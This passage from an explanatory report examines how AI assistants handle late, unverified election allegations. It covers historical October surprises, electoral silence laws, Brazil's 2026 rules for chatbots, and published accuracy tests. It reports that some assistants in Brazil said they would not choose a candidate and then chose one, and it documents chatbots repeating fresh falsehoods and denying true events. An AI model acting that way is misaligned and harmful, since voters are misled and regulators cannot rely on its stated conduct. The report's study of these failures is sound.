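On 28 October 2016, 11 days before the US presidential election, FBI director James Comey told Congress that the bureau had found emails that might be relevant to a closed investigation into Hillary Clinton's use of a private email server as secretary of state. Agents had come across the emails while investigating Anthony Weiner, the estranged husband of one of her aides (Fortune, 2016).

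Comey's letter was clearly genuine, but it established very little. He wrote that the FBI could not yet assess whether the material was significant. On 6 November, two days before election day and after many Americans had already voted, he told Congress that the bureau had reviewed the emails and had not changed its earlier conclusion that Clinton should not face charges.

An assistant asked on 29 October whether the FBI had found more emails should have said yes. If asked whether the FBI had found new evidence of a crime, it should have said that nobody knew, including Comey. The coding that Gratton and colleagues used for presidents would probably class the affair as a fake scandal because Clinton was cleared, even though everything in Comey's letter was accurate.

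Critics accused the FBI of holding the emails for weeks without acting on them, while Comey wrote that he had been briefed only the day before. The emails existed whichever account was right, though the dispute matters for judging his conduct.

### The laptop story, 2020

On 14 October 2020, 20 days before the vote, the New York Post published emails from a laptop that it said Joe Biden's son Hunter had left at a repair shop in Delaware. The newspaper got a copy of the hard drive from Rudy Giuliani, President Trump's lawyer, whose side had held it for weeks. This case fits the model much more closely than either of the earlier ones, because the sender was a political operative who had damaging material and could choose when to release it.

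Facebook limited the story's reach before fact-checkers had assessed it. Twitter blocked links to it under its rules on hacked material and locked the Post out of its account. Twitter changed the rules within two days, but the Post did not get its account back until 30 October. More than 50 former intelligence officials signed a letter saying the affair looked like a Russian operation, but acknowledged having no evidence of Russian involvement.

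Much of the material later proved authentic. In 2022, the Washington Post gave a copy of the drive to two security experts. One verified nearly 22,000 of about 129,000 emails using the digital signatures that some mail servers attach to messages. The experts could not verify most of the drive, partly because several people had handled it and copied files onto it. In 2024, federal prosecutors used the laptop as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial on gun charges.

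In the best-known email, from 2015, an adviser to a Ukrainian energy company thanked Hunter Biden for the chance to meet his father. Robert Graham, a security researcher, verified its signature at the end of October 2020, a few days before the vote. This showed that the email was real, but not that Joe Biden had done anything for the company. His campaign said his official schedules showed no such meeting. An assistant could have reported both facts by then. Two weeks earlier, it could only have said that nobody outside the newspaper had authenticated the emails and nobody had shown them to be fake.

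### When lateness is weak evidence

Lateness is a reason for suspicion mainly when someone could have released the material earlier and chose not to. A month before the 2016 election, the Washington Post published an 11-year-old tape in which Donald Trump boasted about groping women. The newspaper said it had obtained the unedited video only hours earlier, though its source may have waited. Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin (2016) describe a more suspicious delay in an earlier draft of the bombshell paper. Six days before Russia's 2012 presidential election, state television reported a plot to kill Vladimir Putin. The channel said it had known for ten days and did not explain the delay.

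Claims released early can also be false. The same draft gives the example of the documents about George W. Bush's military service that CBS broadcast on 8 September 2004, almost two months before the vote. Twelve days later, the network reported that its source had lied.

True stories can also come out late, because investigations take time and people look hardest at candidates when an election is near. Gratton and colleagues accept that if real scandals were more likely to surface towards the end of a term, they would cluster there too. Fake scandals could still surface later on average, but the difference might be small.

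Other claims could not have appeared any earlier. If a pipe bursts on Monday night, nobody can report it the Friday before, so the timing of the hypothetical polling-place post is no reason to doubt it. The withdrawal video is doubtful mainly because candidates rarely quit two days before a vote, which makes the claim unlikely from the start, whatever the poster's motives. The argument about strategic timing fits the bribe document best, since whoever held it may have been able to publish it months before. But if they found it only that week, its late release is no reason for suspicion.

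The model also depends on the sender having at least some idea of whether her material will hold up. Someone who forwards a post to a neighbourhood group usually doesn't know this and sends it on as soon as she sees it, so her timing is not evidence either way. The relevant date is when the original source got the material, which an assistant may have no way to learn if it finds only copies of the post.

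## What do electoral silence laws forbid, and would they reach an assistant's answer?

Many countries deal with the danger of late claims through electoral silence laws, which ban campaigning, usually from a day or two before a vote until the polls close. Lawmakers designed most of these bans for leaflets, rallies and broadcasts, long before people used chatbots. Brazil has since written a rule specifically for AI assistants, which was in force for its October 2026 elections.

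### What five countries ban

| Country | When silence starts | What the law bans | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Midnight at the start of the day before the vote | Leaflets, meetings and campaign messages sent to the public electronically; new opinion polls | €3,750 fine for campaigning |
| Argentina | 48 hours before polls open | Public campaigning; opinion polls | Fine |
| Slovakia | 48 hours before voting day | Campaigning; opinion polls | Fine |
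| India | 48 hours before polls close | Public meetings; showing the public "election matter" by film, television or similar means | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Brazil | Voting day for most campaigning; the Thursday before for radio and television advertising | On voting day, canvassing and new campaign posts online | Six months to a year of detention or community service, plus a fine, for voting-day offences |

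The French and Indian bans apply to everyone, not only to candidates. Britain's much narrower rule bars broadcasters from reporting on the campaign while polling stations are open. Parties can campaign until polls close, and newspapers and websites face no extra restrictions.

These laws apply unevenly to online speech. France bans new campaign posts but allows pages published before the deadline to stay up. Brazil applies the same rule on voting day. India's statute predates the internet, and its ban doesn't cover newspapers. In 2019 the large platforms agreed to a voluntary code under which they act within three hours when India's election commission reports a breach of the silence period.

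Whether a silence law would reach an assistant's answer depends largely on what counts as campaigning. Until 2016, Slovenian authorities prosecuted and fined people for praising or criticising a candidate on voting day, even in a restaurant. One defendant had written "Great interview! Worth reading!" on Facebook. The country's Supreme Court then ruled that not every opinion is propaganda. Under the old approach, almost anything an assistant wrote about a candidate on voting day might have been illegal.

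### Why silence, and what is wrong with it

Supporters of electoral silence usually argue that it gives voters some time to think without pressure and prevents attacks that the other side has no time to answer.

To address the second problem, France has a separate rule that bars candidates from raising a new matter of controversy so late that opponents can't usefully reply before the campaign ends. The rule applies whether or not the accusation is true, so it can keep accurate information from voters. It binds only candidates, so it can't be used against an anonymous account.

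The best-known objection to electoral silence laws comes from a case in Alabama. On 6 November 1962, the Birmingham Post-Herald urged its readers to vote that day for a new form of city government. State law made it a crime to solicit votes on election day, and prosecutors charged the editor, James Mills. Alabama's highest court upheld the law as a reasonable way to protect voters from last-minute accusations that nobody could answer or check in time.

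The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Mills v. Alabama* (1966). Justice Hugo Black wrote that a state could not punish an editor for urging people to vote one way or the other. He also found the state's argument flawed, because the law let people make accusations until the last minute of the day before the election and then made it a crime to answer them on election day, "the only time they can be effectively answered". Mills's editorial was partly a reply, since it attacked the mayor for announcing on the eve of the vote that he would stop city employees from talking to reporters.

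The ruling rested on press freedom, not on this observation, but the observation applies to silence laws anywhere. Starting the silence earlier doesn't help much. Under a 48-hour ban, a candidate can make an accusation five minutes before the deadline, and a rival who obeys the law then has five minutes to answer it instead of two days. In 2017, Macron's campaign released its statement four minutes before the deadline.

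People who break silence laws have an even bigger advantage. The fake Macri video in Buenos Aires and the Slovak recording both appeared after the silence period had begun. The bans did not stop the people concerned from issuing denials, so they may hinder a short denial less than any follow-up, such as a press conference or a detailed rebuttal.

A silence law that binds candidates but leaves reporters and officials free would be easier to defend, because campaigns would have to stop making new accusations while journalists could spend the remaining hours checking the old ones. Courts disagree about how much silence a free country can tolerate. Hungary's constitutional court struck down a ban on opinion polls in 2007 but upheld the silence on campaigning. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Burson v. Freeman* (1992) that a state may ban campaigning close to a polling place. The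 country has no general silence law, so none applied to the voters who asked chatbots about the 2026 midterms.

### Brazil's rules for October 2026

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) decides election disputes and writes the detailed rules for each election. Its judges unanimously adopted *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) on 2 March, seven months before the first round.

One of its rules bans new AI-made content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or other public figure, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it ends. Nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote this content, even if it is labelled as synthetic. Platforms must remove it at once, without waiting for a court order. In a companion resolution, the TSE (2026) classed unlawful AI content as misuse of the media and, in some circumstances, abuse of power.

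The judge who drafted the rules, Kassio Nunes Marques, wrote that the 72-hour ban was meant to prevent unwelcome surprises at the most critical time. Another judge, Dias Toffoli, called it "technological silence", according to the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026). He also stressed that campaigns may never use bots to spread messages, even true ones.

Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), lawyers and researchers from three Brazilian digital-rights groups, thought the ban was well meant but badly worded. In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, they presume that the judges had the fake Macri video in mind. But Brazil had already banned deepfakes throughout the campaign in 2024, so the new rule may forbid only what was already illegal. That depends on whether "deepfake" covers any synthetic voice or image of a person, or only material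 realistic enough to pass as genuine. In *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the court was still working on a definition five weeks before the vote, after an AI avatar of former president Jair Bolsonaro had campaigned despite a ban on his communications.

The ban would clearly cover a fake withdrawal video. It might not cover a forgery like the medical report on Guilherme Boulos, because a forger doesn't need AI to fake a signature. The ban can also restrict how a candidate replies to a late accusation. She could post an ordinary video, but not one that used AI to translate her words into an indigenous language, even if it were labelled.

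A judge may also require whoever posted the material to prove that it is lawful and accurate if it would be too hard for the person complaining to prove that AI was used. Boselli and colleagues warn that campaigns could use this rule against authentic recordings. Someone who shares a genuine clip often has no record of how it was made, and has little time to find one two days before a vote.

### What Brazil tells chatbots not to do

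The resolution also regulates assistants directly. Companies that offer AI systems may not let them rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates or parties, even if a user asks. The systems also may not give opinions, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone "directly or indirectly", including in automated answers. These rules bind the AI companies, although Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, described the package as applying to candidates and political parties. They have no 72-hour limit and apply well before the final days.

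Nunes Marques said the rule was meant to keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide to vote. Boselli and colleagues welcomed it because a chatbot answers privately and tailors its answers to the user, so journalists and rival campaigns can't easily spot errors or unequal treatment.

Companies had trouble complying, or perhaps did not try hard enough. *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026) reported that eleven platforms sent the court plans that mentioned AI labels and ways to avoid recommending a vote. Yet civil-society groups that tested assistants before the campaign found several that apparently broke the rule. Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE*, published on 5 September, reported that electoral prosecutors had opened an inquiry and written to the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek,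 Claude and Perplexity. Later that month, The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) described assistants that declined to choose a candidate and then chose one.

Even "prioritise" is hard to define. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, reported on a study by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university. The assistants avoided recommending a candidate, but they named President Lula first in 98.7% of answers that mentioned both him and his rival Flávio Bolsonaro. According to the article, this was not a sign of political preference. An answer that mentions both has to name one of them first, and many writers would start with the sitting president.

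Enforcement was weak because, as Bahia Notícias reported, the court lacked staff and had no direct penalty for an AI company that broke the rule. It could withdraw permission to sell election advertising, but that would affect only Meta and the video app Kwai, which sold such ads. Anything more required a party or a prosecutor to go to court. Users also get different answers, so a company can dispute whether one screenshot shows how its assistant usually behaves.

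The court could act against particular people more easily. *Brazil Court Bars False Posts Before Vote* (Morales, 2026) reports that shortly before the runoff on 25 October, the court barred two politicians, Nikolas Ferreira and Pablo Marçal, from posting falsehoods until after the vote, with a fine of about $20,000 per post. Two years earlier, Marçal had posted the forged report on Boulos while a candidate himself. Such an order leaves everyone else free to reply. But a judge can punish a false post only after someone has established that it is false, so such an order does little about a claim still unverified on voting day.

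### Is a private answer campaigning?

Suppose a French voter asks an assistant on the eve of an election whether a candidate has a criminal record, and it replies that a court convicted him in 2011. The answer could change her vote, but it would not normally fall under the French ban, which covers messages "having the character of electoral propaganda". India defines election matter as material intended or calculated to influence the result. If the answer went on to say "so you should vote for his opponent", it would be much closer to campaigning in both countries.

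The French and Indian bans also concern communication to the public, which may include even an answer that one person reads on her own phone. Under France's 2004 law on the digital economy, online communication to the public includes data sent at an individual's request, unless it is private correspondence. It is an open question whether an exchange with a machine can be private correspondence.

Brazil's resolution exempts messages that a person sends privately, or in a closed group, to people who have agreed to receive them. A voter can therefore forward an assistant's reply to her family without breaking the campaign rules. The exemption covers only individuals, so it would not protect the company whose assistant wrote the reply.

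The number of readers may matter as well. WhatsApp channels let one sender reach a huge audience. In October 2026 the TSE defined when such a channel counts as a campaign tool and set a daily fine of about $99,000 for Meta, WhatsApp's owner (Fonseca, 2026, *Brazil Court Sets Rules on Campaign Channels*). Days later the judges were considering a draft rule to block channels with more than 200,000 users for the 48 hours before the runoff (Morales, 2026, *Court Weighs Ban on Big WhatsApp Channels*). An assistant can write similar answers to far more than 200,000 people, but each of them has to ask, and they may not all get the same reply.

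Some assistants also answer in public. On X, a user can tag Grok under someone else's post, and anyone can read the reply. It would be hard to argue that such a reply is private rather than published, though a silence law might still not cover it if it is purely factual.

Libel law also matters here. Telling just one other person can count as publication, so an assistant that falsely tells one voter that the senator took a bribe could expose its developer to a claim at any time of year.

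A plain factual answer in a private chat therefore probably falls outside the French and Indian bans, and outside Argentina's ban on public campaigning. But none of these laws mentions assistants, and courts do not seem to have ruled on whether the laws apply to them.

Brazil is the hardest case, because its rule forbids AI systems to disfavour a candidate even indirectly. Suppose reporters have just confirmed a candidate's old arrest, as they did with George W. Bush in 2000, and a Brazilian voter asks an assistant whether the story is true. Answering yes would hurt the candidate. The assistant would have to withhold an established fact if the rule concerns the effect of an answer, but if it concerns advocacy, the assistant could confirm the arrest as long as it didn't tell her what to do about it. The advocacy reading fits better with the judges' stated aim and with the other items in the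 list, which are opinions, preferences and voting recommendations. The 2026 complaints that Bahia Notícias described centred on ranking and recommending candidates, so they would not have settled which reading is correct.

The 72-hour ban covers AI-made content that uses a candidate's "statements", which, read literally, includes an assistant's report of her denial. But the ban forbids publishing such content, and it belongs to an article about campaign material, so a private summary of what she said is probably safe. A voter who posts the same summary publicly on the eve of the vote can be less sure that doing so is allowed.

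### What EU law adds

The European Union leaves electoral silence laws to its member states, but it regulates large online services. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections. The European Commission's guidelines of April 2024 list AI-generated content among those risks.

These duties apply to Microsoft's Copilot where it is part of the Bing search engine. When *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the law, it was unclear whether the duties also applied to standalone chatbots. The act mainly concerns material that users supply, whereas a chatbot's provider runs the model that writes the answer. Two assistants could therefore give a voter the same reply under different legal duties if only one of them is part of a search engine.

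The EU's AI Act contains little about individual answers. Its preamble lists harm to democratic processes among the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, and their developers must assess and reduce such large-scale risks. Stanusch and colleagues' conclusion that the act does not address risks from false or misleading information is therefore a little too sweeping. The act also classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. A general assistant isn't built for that purpose, even if an answer changes someone's mind.

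Both acts regulate how a company manages risk. A developer might have to show that it had planned for a surge of questions about a fake video of a candidate withdrawing, but neither act specifies what the assistant should say about a scanned letter that nobody has authenticated.

### What an assistant can borrow from these laws

An assistant would be sensible to voluntarily follow the French rule against raising new controversies too late. If a voter asks on Monday night what time the polls open, the assistant has no reason to mention the bribe letter. Answering her questions about the letter is different, because she has raised the subject herself.

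*Mills v. Alabama* also suggests that an assistant describing an accusation should look for the reply and report it in the same answer, even if the accusation has fifty pages of coverage and the reply is a single post from an hour ago. The assistant can judge separately how much weight the reply deserves.

The French and Brazilian laws also allow older material to stay online during the silence period. An assistant can likewise keep stating facts that were already well established, such as a conviction from years ago, while being more careful about claims that appeared that afternoon.

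The comparison fails because silence has a different effect in each case. A broadcaster that doesn't mention a rumour keeps it from viewers who haven't heard it, but someone who asks an assistant about a rumour has normally heard it already. Suppose 10,000 people have watched the withdrawal video and 500 of them ask an assistant whether it is real. Declining to discuss the video wouldn't undo anyone's exposure to it, and those 500 would miss a chance to learn that the candidate denies it. Like the Alabama law, the assistant's silence would block the reply to a charge that voters had already heard.

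This argument is weaker for a user who has heard only that "something came out" about the senator, because the answer would then supply the details. It doesn't apply at all to news alerts, which, like broadcasts, reach people who didn't ask for them. An alert carrying an unverified accusation on the eve of a vote would do what silence laws were written to prevent.

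## How often are assistants right about claims that nobody has checked yet?

Nobody seems to have measured how often assistants are right about unchecked allegations made in the last days before a vote. Across several related tests from 2026, assistants did well on old falsehoods that fact-checkers had answered many times, but they made many mistakes about newer claims.

### Asking before the fact-check is out

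Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran the closest test. Starting in February 2026, the reporter on each article wrote a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask. Full Fact put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing the article, and again afterwards. The first round closely resembles the eve of an election, because the claim was already circulating and the models couldn't find Full Fact's check online.

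Full Fact listed 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 from before publication and six from afterwards. One entry can cover several models, so the 33 entries represent 60 wrong answers, 23 of them from Grok.

Several of the errors concerned politics. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook an AI-generated image shared by the MP Lee Anderson for a real one, and Grok accepted as real an AI-generated video of Keir Starmer responding to criticism of the government. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash described a Green Party candidate's Bengali-language campaign video as an election victory celebration. Grok also treated an unrelated lease notice from Manchester City Council as evidence that preparations for "Number 10 North" had begun before Andy Burnham became MP for Makerfield. An assistant could make the same mistake with the invented bribe document if it found a real road contract and treated it as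 proof of the payment.

Several answers improved after a fact-check appeared. Every model that had misread the Green Party video corrected its answer, and so did Grok on the lease notice. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still described footage of a September 2025 march as being from May 2026, and Grok still treated an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest as real. Before another fact-check, Grok correctly answered that Starmer had not banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK, but falsely attributed a remark to Mamdani. Afterward, it dropped the remark but introduced a new error by denying that he was mayor.

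Full Fact did not publish the number of questions it asked, so readers can't turn these counts into an error rate. If it asked each of the five models 50 questions, 60 wrong answers out of 250 would be an error rate of 24%. If it asked each model 200 questions, the rate would be 6%.

OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact had sent its questions through the companies' APIs, which software developers use to query a model, and OpenAI replied that this was not the ChatGPT most people use. It also pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files themselves. That objection affects most of the list, since all but about six of the 33 entries concern a picture or a video. However, a voter in a hurry might well paste in a link instead of the file.

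Google complained that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that when its own staff retested the claims on the Gemini website, it consistently debunked them. Full Fact's articles were online by then, so the retest shows only that the website handles claims well once someone has published a check. The complaint about age is fair for two of the three Gemini models. The third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, belonged to what Full Fact called Google's most recent generation, and it gave seven of the 60 wrong answers.

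Full Fact also has a stake in the result, because it argues that chatbots cannot replace fact-checkers and is developing its own benchmark for chatbots.

The five months included the elections of 7 May 2026 in Wales, Scotland and parts of England, so Full Fact may have some answers from the last days before a vote. However, its list doesn't give dates for individual questions.

### The Talarico video after one day

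A fake accusation against James Talarico appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas. Almost 24 hours later, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, asked assistants whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by Jessica Brandt, reports that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, also repeated it and cited sources that didn't mention the matter. Google turns these summaries off for some queries about developing news, but evidently not for this one.

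Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), dated 21 October, quickly rebutted the video and includes a denial from the real man whose name it used. NewsGuard asked its question that morning, so the article may not have been online yet.

NewsGuard's question was harder than it looks. Answering "no" would have been inaccurate, because a video had accused him. Answering "yes" without mentioning the lack of evidence would have been literally true but would still have misled a Texan about to vote.

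An error rate can't be estimated from one claim. But this test put a real accusation, during a real election, to products that voters were using that week, which none of the larger tests did.

### False stories from the past few months

NewsGuard had also worked with NPR on a larger test in mid-July. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The testers wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one along the lines of "did this happen?" and one that presupposed the story was true, about why it had happened. They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with access to the web.

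NPR's reporters then checked three things about each answer:

- whether it began with an accurate yes or no, or challenged the false premise straight away
- whether it accurately analysed the premise or the sources at any point
- whether it ended with the right conclusion

An answer counted as a debunk if it passed on all three, a complete fail if it failed on all three, and "muddled" if it fell in between. On average the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, so roughly 45 of the 180 answers were muddled or complete fails.

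An answer from Meta AI shows why the reporters cared about the order of information. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The answer didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that Meta AI had found no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped after two paragraphs would have missed this.

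In NPR's count, chatbots still left false stories completely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. AI summaries above search results did so more often. This is one reason for a voter to ask an assistant rather than use ordinary search.

Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. NewsGuard has a commercial interest, since it sells its ratings and its data on false claims, including to AI companies. The larger problem for this question is that NewsGuard had fact-checked all of the stories, and some had been around for seven months.

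NewsGuard's earlier audits used older models and found worse results. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reported that in June 2025, 11 chatbots repeated false claims in 94 of 330 answers, or 28%. They gave no real response in another 38 answers, which NewsGuard also counted as failures. If a claim is still unresolved, that rule could penalize an assistant for declining to guess.

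The most repeated falsehood in that audit was that a Chinese military cargo plane had flown to Iran during the Iran-Israel war. Six of the 11 chatbots stated this as fact six days after the claim first appeared. Britain's Telegraph had also carried the story, so a chatbot searching for a reputable source would have found one.

The rate of false answers in NewsGuard's monitor had reached 35% by August 2025, up from 18% a year before, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). A smaller test in late April 2026 used ten pro-Kremlin claims and covered only the free version of Claude, which repeated the falsehoods 15% of the time, according to Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot and the fake Meloni quotes*.

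### Why one test found errors in a third of election answers

Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI systems, published a much worse figure in May 2026, after asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok 3,136 questions about news and current affairs. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. For Grok the figure was nearly 52%, according to the fuller version of the story in The Star, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

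The scoring explains much of this. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, former officials, economists, journalists and other experts defined a good answer. The company then adjusted a set of AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time, and had them grade all 12,542 answers. A single wrong detail counted as an error. Claude, for instance, attributed two quotations about campaign strategy to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier, when NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. The scoring gives that mistake the same weight as a more serious one, such as telling a voter that a forged letter is genuine.

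The 36% is the share of election answers with at least one error, so it doesn't measure how often assistants accept false rumours. Forum AI's most quoted figure, that 90% of election answers were flawed, is even broader because it includes answers with a partisan lean or poorly chosen sources.

The judges disagreed with the experts in 14% of cases overall. If they disagreed as often about accuracy, grading mistakes could account for much of ChatGPT's 9% error rate across all topics. Such mistakes probably would not explain the gap between ChatGPT and Grok, which had errors in 43% of its answers.

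Campbell Brown, who runs Forum AI and used to head news partnerships at Meta, told Bloomberg that AI companies are "grading their own homework". She may be right, but her company is in the business of outside grading. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it would welcome reviewing the underlying data.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story by McQue, describes newer results on questions about how to vote. They come from a study that the Dewey Square Group carried out for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which put real voters' questions to seven AI products. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, and ChatGPT one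 time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

Those questions are much easier than the invented polling-place post, because election offices had published the rules long before.

### Old falsehoods are much easier

Assistants appear to do far better on claims that have circulated for years. In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues collected 300 answers in English from six models to leading questions. The models refuted the misleading claim in 91% of the answers and affirmed it in only four answers. No model affirmed one more than 4% of the time. Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous answers to 22% of the questions and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18%, while the other four models did so at most 4% of the time.

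The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, found similar resistance in a study it ran between February and August. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, discussed the results with Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, and every chatbot disputed every theory even when pressed repeatedly. However, one answer in three contained a factual error. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) gives an example from the study. Claude firmly rejected the idea that someone could rig an election by bribing a single worker, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

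Courts, reporters and election officials have been answering these claims since at least 2020, and a model can find their answers in its training text and by searching. Nobody has published an answer to an allegation that is one hour old, so a model's skill at repeating published refutations is of little use for it.

The ISD results hint at this. The models did better on specific past fraud claims than on vaguer worries, and five of the six failed to refute a question about ballot harvesting, the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute such differences to the amount of past fact-checking. Some of the hesitation may have been justified, though, because North Carolina ordered a new congressional election after a real ballot-harvesting scandal in 2018. The researchers describe their findings as an encouraging best case and warn against extending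 them to emerging or local claims.

Norden is more hopeful, because new stories about election fraud tend to reuse old themes. Information about why earlier claims of ballot-box stuffing were false helps a model assess the next one. It doesn't help with the invented withdrawal video or the bribe letter, because they concern one candidate and one senator, and what happened in other elections can't settle either claim.

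Chatbots are also unreliable at judging whether a clip like the withdrawal video is AI-made. The Brennan Center used AI tools to make fake election images, video and audio, then asked chatbots whether the material was authentic. Most got it wrong, sometimes about images they had generated themselves. Ahmed and his colleagues tried again after a California law began requiring companies to include data about an image's origin and to offer free detection tools, and the chatbots still failed to spot AI-generated images. A voter who sees the withdrawal video would therefore do better to ask whether the candidate has withdrawn than whether the video is AI-made.

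### True events that assistants denied

Most of these tests barely measure whether assistants can recognize true claims. Every story in the NPR test was false, as were nearly all the claims in Full Fact's list. An assistant that called every claim false would have scored 100% on NPR's test, but it would wrongly dismiss every true claim that a voter asked about.

Assistants sometimes deny true claims. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time on 3 January 2026, hours after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked four AI products why the United States had invaded the country and captured him. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes Wired's description of the test, which used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as most people do.

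ChatGPT denied that the US had invaded Venezuela and captured Nicolás Maduro. *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, by Marcus, recounts that it blamed "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation" for the belief. Perplexity, an AI search service, also got the news wrong, while Gemini got it right. Claude's answer changed halfway through, according to Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. It first said that no such events had happened as of its training cutoff, then searched the web, found ten news sources and summarised the morning's events.

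Wired's question was a leading one, like half of those in the NPR test, but its premise was true. ChatGPT's denial would have earned full marks if Russia had made up the raid. This was not a difficult case, because news organisations were already covering the raid. Far less information was available on the evening in 2000 when a Maine television station confirmed George W. Bush's old arrest, and an assistant that relied only on its training would have denied that story just as confidently.

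OpenAI has since replaced the version of ChatGPT that Wired tested. Assistants can usually report fresh news once journalists have covered it, and many scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions about same-day stories in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*. But Full Fact's list, which is more recent than the Venezuela case, also includes assistants wrongly denying things that were true. Grok denied that Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales, which would have told a Welsh voter the opposite of the party's position. Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and repeated the error after Full Fact had published its check. Full Fact had also found Grok dismissing a police video of a crowd at a London rally as old footage from 2020.

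These cases show that assistants sometimes deny true claims, but not how often. Testers have given assistants hundreds of false claims and counted how many they accepted. Nobody seems to have run the same test with true but surprising claims, so we can't yet compare how often the two errors occur.

### What a proper test would need

The tests differ most in how old their claims were.

| Test | When | Models or products | Age of the claims |
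|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact | Five months from February 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro; ChatGPT 5; Grok 4 | New enough that Full Fact had not yet published its check |
| NewsGuard's Talarico question, in the Council on Foreign Relations article | 21 October 2026 | Gemini, Copilot and AI Overview all failed | One day |
| NPR and NewsGuard | Mid-July 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Claude | Up to about seven months |
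| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | Mixed, with questions on the news in general |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Muse Spark, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mostly years |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer generations than the numbered models in the table, and those may well do better. The Talarico result, the only one here on day-old claims from the autumn, isn't encouraging.

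None of these tests measured how assistants handle unverified allegations in the final days before a real vote, but Full Fact's method is close enough to adapt. Testers would collect the allegations that spread in the last week of a campaign, including those that later proved true, and ask the consumer versions of the assistants about each one an hour, six hours and a day after it appeared. They would repeat each question several times, since answers vary from run to run, and publish the total number of questions.

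Grading would also have to change. Full Fact and NPR could mark answers against a finished fact-check. For a claim nobody has checked, the fair standard is what anyone could have known at the time, so "nobody has confirmed this yet" would be the right answer at noon even if a court record proved the story true by six.

A single election might not produce enough claims to measure an assistant's error rate precisely. If an assistant got five out of 20 wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. Testers would need to pool several elections to narrow that range.

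## Why do assistants go wrong on fresh political news?

Suppose that on Sunday evening a voter who has seen the invented withdrawal video asks an assistant, "Why did the candidate withdraw?" To answer well, the assistant has to search the web, find pages about the right person and the right day, judge how reliable those pages are, and notice that the question assumes a withdrawal nobody has confirmed. It can fail at any of these steps.

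The most detailed evidence on where answers go wrong comes from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an audit by researchers mostly based at Stanford University. It tested six assistants on same-day news for 14 days in February 2026. Each day, the researchers collected articles from six of the BBC's regional services and had a language model write 25 multiple-choice questions per service. Over the 14 days, this produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers.

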